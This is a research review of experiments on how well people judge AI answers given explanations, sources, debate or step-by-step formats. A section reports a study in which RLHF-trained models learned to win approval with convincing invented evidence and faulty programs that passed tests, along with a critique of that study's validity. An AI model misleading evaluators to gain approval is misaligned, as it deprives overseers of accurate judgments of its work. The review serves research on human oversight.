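In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admissions test. In most conditions, an AI suggested an answer and showed how confident it was. Some people also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so copying it was not the best strategy.

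Explanations did not improve people's overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 88% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and 89% when they saw only the suggestion and the AI's confidence. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues think that seeing obvious errors may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

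These participants could do the tasks themselves, and the AI was a simple classifier by today's standards. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, instead used factual questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot test. The researchers prepared responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity and showed them to 308 participants as the output of a fictional language model. Half the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

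| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5. The larger increase for right answers shows that the explanations gave people some useful information. Acceptance of wrong answers was high partly because the questions chosen often had wrong answers that seemed more plausible than the right ones.

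### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a situation closer to that of a beginner reading an expert's work. They gave high school graduates math, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people.

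| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation arguing that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and the one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative, though the table supports this only weakly. The full reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones. The one-sided explanation also increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. However, each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

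Readers were poor judges of which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. They most often thought this of the one-sided explanations, which another model had written afterwards, and least often of R1's actual reasoning.

Readers' impressions of R1's reasoning were slightly informative about whether its answer was right. The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when readers found the reasoning helpful, and about 56% when they did not. Half of all the answers were wrong, so an answer was only slightly more likely than average to be wrong when a reader found its reasoning unhelpful.

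### Training a model to win approval

A model might also learn to write explanations that people approve of whether or not the explanations are correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's work before and after such training.

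For one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. For another, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Training for the programming task used two simple tests in place of human ratings.

After the models were trained, people accepted a larger share of their wrong answers. On the reading questions, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one source of ratings and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models barely became more accurate. Their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often and contained more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote for them.

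These results have a large caveat, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code. For the reading questions, the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that predicted ratings never saw the passage. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

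Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two versions of the reading task, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards without becoming more accurate. The newer model may explain some of the change, because that problem also disappeared when they used the newer model with shortened passages. They did not repeat the tests with people. The 2024 results still show that people can become worse at catching errors when a model's writing changes, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

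### Hearing the other side

In another approach, called *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers often compare this with having a single adviser argue for an assigned answer, whether it is right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 over 896 sessions. Half of the sessions used a single GPT-4o adviser and the rest used two GPT-4o debaters. People gave an answer, read the arguments, asked questions over three rounds, and answered again.

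The single adviser was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. The published figures imply that agreement with it rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued against it. Overall, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate.

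Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Part of the debate group's gain may also be due to chance, because people who only guess average 50% on their second try, however badly they did on the first. Discussing the debate in small groups after reading it did not improve accuracy further.

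Reading both sides can also make people doubt right answers. In the exam experiment, readers who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted 11 percentage points fewer wrong answers than readers who saw only arguments for it, but also 6 points fewer right ones. If those figures are accurate, two-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments only when more than about 36% of the answers are wrong. Below that, they could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

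In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the model was usually right. Each of their 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An older OpenAI model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. All participants could talk to this model before giving a final answer, and half of them first read arguments for both options.

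Those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. Copying the model's original answers would have given 75%.

### Contradictions, sources and separate steps

A reader who doesn't know a subject can still notice that an explanation contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is only about half. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, and 16.7% when it did not, so most still agreed with the model even when its explanation contained evidence against its answer.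 The difference may partly reflect the questions, because only three of the twelve had contradictory explanations and the researchers had not planted the contradictions.

Links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, but helped less when the response also contained an explanation. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and several wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

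Breaking a solution into steps may make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to grade-school math problems. Some read the reasoning as ordinary text, while others saw it as separate steps, as lines of simplified code, or as a diagram connecting each number to the calculation that used it. The table shows how they did.

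| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the middle column. The last column is better evidence, because students had to say where the error was. But the new formats also added color-coding and a summary of the problem, so the improvement may not come from the separate steps alone. These students could also have solved the problems themselves. Showing a step separately may not help as much if the reader doesn't know the rule it relies on.

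Stating assumptions could help with that, although none of these experiments tested it separately. If the 2 = 1 proof includes the condition for cancelling, a beginner can check that condition against line 1 and find the error without knowing why the condition matters.

### Questions from people who don't know the answer

A question can bring out an assumption that an author left unstated, but an explanation can make people less inclined to ask. When Kim and colleagues showed people a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it had one.

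The conversations that Recchia and colleagues recorded give some idea of what questions can achieve. Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. The researchers read those 72 conversations to find out how:

- In 40, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from the model's replies to different questions, or both.
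- In 20, the model had supported the right answer this time, probably because of how the person worded the question or because its answers vary at random.
- The other 12 included mistakes in recording an answer, one person who already knew it, and people who had learned nothing useful.

Questioning the model therefore seems to have helped in about a fifth of the cases where it had been wrong. The evidence comes from reading conversations after the experiment, not from comparing people who could ask questions with people who couldn't. In those 40 cases, it was the audience that found a problem, whether or not the model admitted one.

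There is less evidence that a novice's questions lead the author to real errors. In the clearest example from the earlier experiments, a student admitted a mistake when SimStudent asked why a step was wrong, but that was a single reply. A question can also cast doubt on a correct claim, as the question about the cornea did.

The single advisers in the debate experiments also took questions, yet people were no better at judging the claims afterwards. Those advisers were told to defend their side, so a good objection was unlikely to make them give up a wrong answer. An author who wants to find mistakes might respond differently to such an objection.

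The advice given to participants in the law and medicine experiment included asking the model for specific facts before asking for an answer, and presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. If the model said that both options were true, a person with no legal training could tell that something was wrong. They still had to work out which of the two options to reject, whereas a beginner who finds a contradiction in a proof may have dozens of steps to choose from and may need the author's help to find the bad one.
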